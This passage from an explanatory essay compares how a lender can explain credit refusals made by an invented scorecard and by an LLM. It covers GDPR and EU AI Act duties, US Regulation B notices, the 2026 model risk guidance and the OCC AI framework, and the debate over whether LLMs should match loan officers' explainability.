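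A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. The owner of a secret scorecard can easily give it to a judge, but a lender that uses a vendor's closed LLM has only the prompts and outputs to hand over. Even with the model's weights, a judge would learn little about why the lender refused a particular applicant.

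The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, including one that would let a lender rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

A separate EU directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also covers decisions that are only partly automated. If a lender's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask a person at the lender to explain the assessment clearly and review the decision. An applicant could use this right even if a loan officer made the final decision with the help of a score.

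### The AI Act's later deadlines

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the systems, make them log their operation automatically and design them so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assign competent staff to that oversight, keep the logs and tell applicants about the systems' use.

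These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published that July, postponed many of them. According to COBALT's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the new date for credit assessment is 2 December 2027, and the stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards, and the bodies that check systems against them, were not ready.

The start date of the Act's right to an explanation (Article 86) is less clear. A person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if the decision isn't fully automated.

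The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is not in those sections, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no credit system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that Article 86 has nothing to apply to before then. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains a more reliable basis for a claim by an applicant who was refused without human involvement.

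Whether the Act covers the invented scorecard is also debatable. The Act defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to produce outputs from inputs, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The lender derived the card's points from past loans by regression, which favours coverage, but the finished card only adds up points, which favours exclusion. An LLM clearly counts as an AI system. If the Act covers both, the lender can state exactly what role either one played in a decision, but it can state the decision's main elements exactly only for the card.

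### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine made the decision. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to send notices that specifically and accurately explain the principal reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to tell the applicant about the decision. Under the regulation, the lender cannot give "failed to achieve a qualifying score" as a reason.

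Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives an applicant must relate to factors the lender actually scored or considered, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so US law requires less than the EU Court does on this point.

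For scoring systems, the commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons, including finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. For the invented applicant, these shortfalls are 3.2 points on the payment record, 0.5 on savings and 0.4 on home ownership, which match the Shapley values calculated earlier.

Another accepted method compares the applicant with people who only just passed. Four combinations of answers on the card add up to exactly 6 points. If the answers are independent, people with those combinations earn an average of 2.9 points for their payment record, 0.45 for savings and 0.40 for home ownership. The applicant earned no points for any of the three, so both methods give the reasons in the same order. A lender with the card can therefore write a notice in which anyone can check every reason.

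The lender cannot do this calculation for an LLM that reads a whole file, because the LLM has no list of factors with points attached. The lender can estimate the main reasons reasonably well by changing one fact at a time and seeing which changes affect the decision most. But it cannot show that none is missing, because the decision might have depended most on something nobody thought to vary, such as the tone of the applicant's letter. The lender can give exact reasons only if the LLM receives just the five yes/no answers and always gives the same output for the same answers, in which case it amounts to the lookup table described earlier.

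In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender cannot excuse a vague or inaccurate notice by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. The bureau also said that a lender cannot pick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form if that was not the real reason. The circulars interpret the statute and the regulation, which would still require lenders to give specific reasons if the bureau withdrew the circulars.

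| What the lender must or may need to do | Scorecard | LLM that reads the whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Say which personal data it used (GDPR) | Exactly | Exactly for what went into the prompt, approximately for what mattered |
| Describe the procedure actually applied (GDPR) | Exactly | Approximately |
| Say what different data would have changed (GDPR, where appropriate) | Exactly | Exactly for tested changes if decisions repeat, otherwise as a frequency |
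| Explain the system's role (AI Act) | Exactly, if the Act applies | Exactly |
| Explain the decision's main elements (AI Act) | Exactly, if the Act applies | Approximately |
| Give the principal reasons (US) | Exactly | Approximately |
| Be sure that no principal reason is missing (US) | Exactly | Not at all |

An approximate explanation for a refusal can still break the law. If a lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year and its estimate of the main reason is wrong in 5% of cases, it sends 500 inaccurate notices, and neither the lender nor the applicants know which notices are wrong.

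### The 2026 guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors mainly want to know whether a bank could lose money, or break the law, because it relies on a faulty model. From 2011, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which covered quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn data into estimates. That definition was broad enough to include many uses of AI.

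On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance applies only to "complex" quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and fixed rules not based on such theories. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

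The invented scorecard probably falls within the guidance because its points come from a statistical method, although a bank might dispute that five additions are complex. If a manager had chosen the points by intuition, the card would look the same to applicants but would probably count as a fixed rule, which the guidance does not cover. The LLM that decides from the whole file is also outside the guidance. A typed classifier is harder to place because developers usually build one from a generative model, but it writes no text, and the footnote does not define "generative".

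The guidance describes three kinds of check for models within its scope. A bank reviews the model's design, including the choice of data and assumptions. It compares the model's outputs with actual outcomes, which for the scorecard means checking whether about 89% of borrowers with 6 points repay. It also keeps monitoring the model as customers and economic conditions change. The reviewers should be independent experts with enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The guidance mentions measures of interpretability as one way to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate, but it doesn't require every model to be interpretable.

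The amount of checking depends on how much a model matters. A scorecard that decides most of a bank's loans should be checked more closely than one for a minor product. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that depends heavily on complex models may also need it.

The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or to unsafe banking. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance to examiners on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

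The footnote that excludes LLMs from the guidance also tells banks to use their ordinary risk management to decide what controls an excluded system needs. If an LLM reads payslips for the scorecard, its errors also matter under the guidance itself, which lists the quality of inputs among the sources of a model's risk. Validating the scorecard without testing the LLM's readings would leave out the part most likely to fail.

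### What examiners ask about LLMs

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they promised a formal request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative AI, "in the near future". The request was still a plan in June, when CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending. The agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The FDIC has asked for comments that touch on agentic AI, but these concern its examinations of banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

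On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing AI, which US federal agencies now call "super intelligence". The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, including LLMs, and leaves other models to the April guidance. Examiners can sort each use into one of four tiers according to seven factors, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it and how independently the system acts (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026).

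Explainability is another of the seven. Examiners ask whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that would satisfy legal duties, such as telling applicants why they were refused credit, according to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The OCC gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the second. The lender could therefore expect harder questions if an LLM refused the applicant instantly than if an officer did so using the LLM's advice.

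That difference depends on the officer reviewing the system's proposal rather than just clicking a button. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a reviewer may need the expertise, information, time and authority to reject what the system proposes. Under the framework, a single validation before launch may also not be enough for a system whose outputs vary or whose vendor updates it.

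Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also attaches no fixed controls to the tiers, so no particular flip rate makes an LLM acceptable or unacceptable for lending. In the refused applicant's case, the binding rule is still that the lender must give accurate reasons. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* points out that using AI does not change this duty.

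### Should an LLM have to be more explainable than a loan officer?

Some people think the demands on AI are too high. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics overestimate how transparent human decisions are and so expect too much of algorithms. Applied to lending, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Lenders may let loan officers decide, although nobody can inspect the processes in an officer's brain.
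2. An officer who gives relevant reasons, which others can examine and dispute, has explained the decision well enough.
3. An LLM can give reasons of the same kind.
4. What counts as a sufficient explanation should not depend on whether a person or a machine made the decision.

It follows that an LLM need only be as explainable as a loan officer.

The first premise is true, and the earlier stocking experiment suggests that people's accounts of their own choices can be badly wrong. The second premise is weaker. Under US law, an officer's notice has to state the factors the officer actually considered, so a relevant but false reason doesn't comply. The rule still applies to officers, though it is hard to enforce against them because supervisors can seldom prove that a stated reason was false.

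The third premise holds if "the same kind" means reasons that sound relevant and fit the file. It is an empirical question whether an LLM's reasons are as closely connected to its decisions as an officer's are, and the faithfulness studies described earlier did not compare the two directly.

Existing law is divided on the fourth premise. The US notice requirement is the same whether a person or a model decides, while Article 22 of the GDPR gives people extra rights when no human is involved. The strongest reason to treat LLMs and human officers differently is that an LLM's hidden preferences can affect far more applicants than one officer's.

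Wrong refusals do more harm when lenders use the same model, because an applicant refused in error by one lender may be refused by the others too. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, a good applicant who tries all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of five refusals. If all five use the same LLM and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

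A defender of parity can reply that a scorecard sold to many lenders also repeats its mistakes, and that a repeated mistake is easier to find and correct than the varied mistakes of a hundred loan officers. Both points are right. They suggest that how strict the standard is should depend on how many people a system affects, whether it is a scorecard or an LLM, and that testing across thousands of cases is part of the remedy for mistakes made at scale.

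The comparison with loan officers also leaves out the scorecard. By Rudin's argument, the lender should prefer the scorecard wherever it predicts repayment as well as the LLM does. Parity with people is a more persuasive argument for the LLM where no readable model can do the job, such as judging a complaint written in the customer's own words.

Even an exact explanation may not give an applicant what the law is meant to secure, because someone can understand a rule perfectly without knowing whether it is reasonable. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), by the legal scholars Selbst and Barocas, distinguishes between describing a model's rules and explaining why the rules are what they are. It recommends that organisations also document the choices they made while developing a model.

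The scorecard shows the refused applicant that a missed payment lowered the score by 4 points, but not why it lowers the score four times as much as having no savings. The lender can explain the difference from its records of past loans, and the applicant can then object that those records are old or that the lender counted a payment three days late as missed. If an LLM made the decision, the lender may be able to show by testing that the missed payment mattered, but it usually has no comparable record of why the LLM gave the payment that much weight. The applicant therefore has less to dispute.
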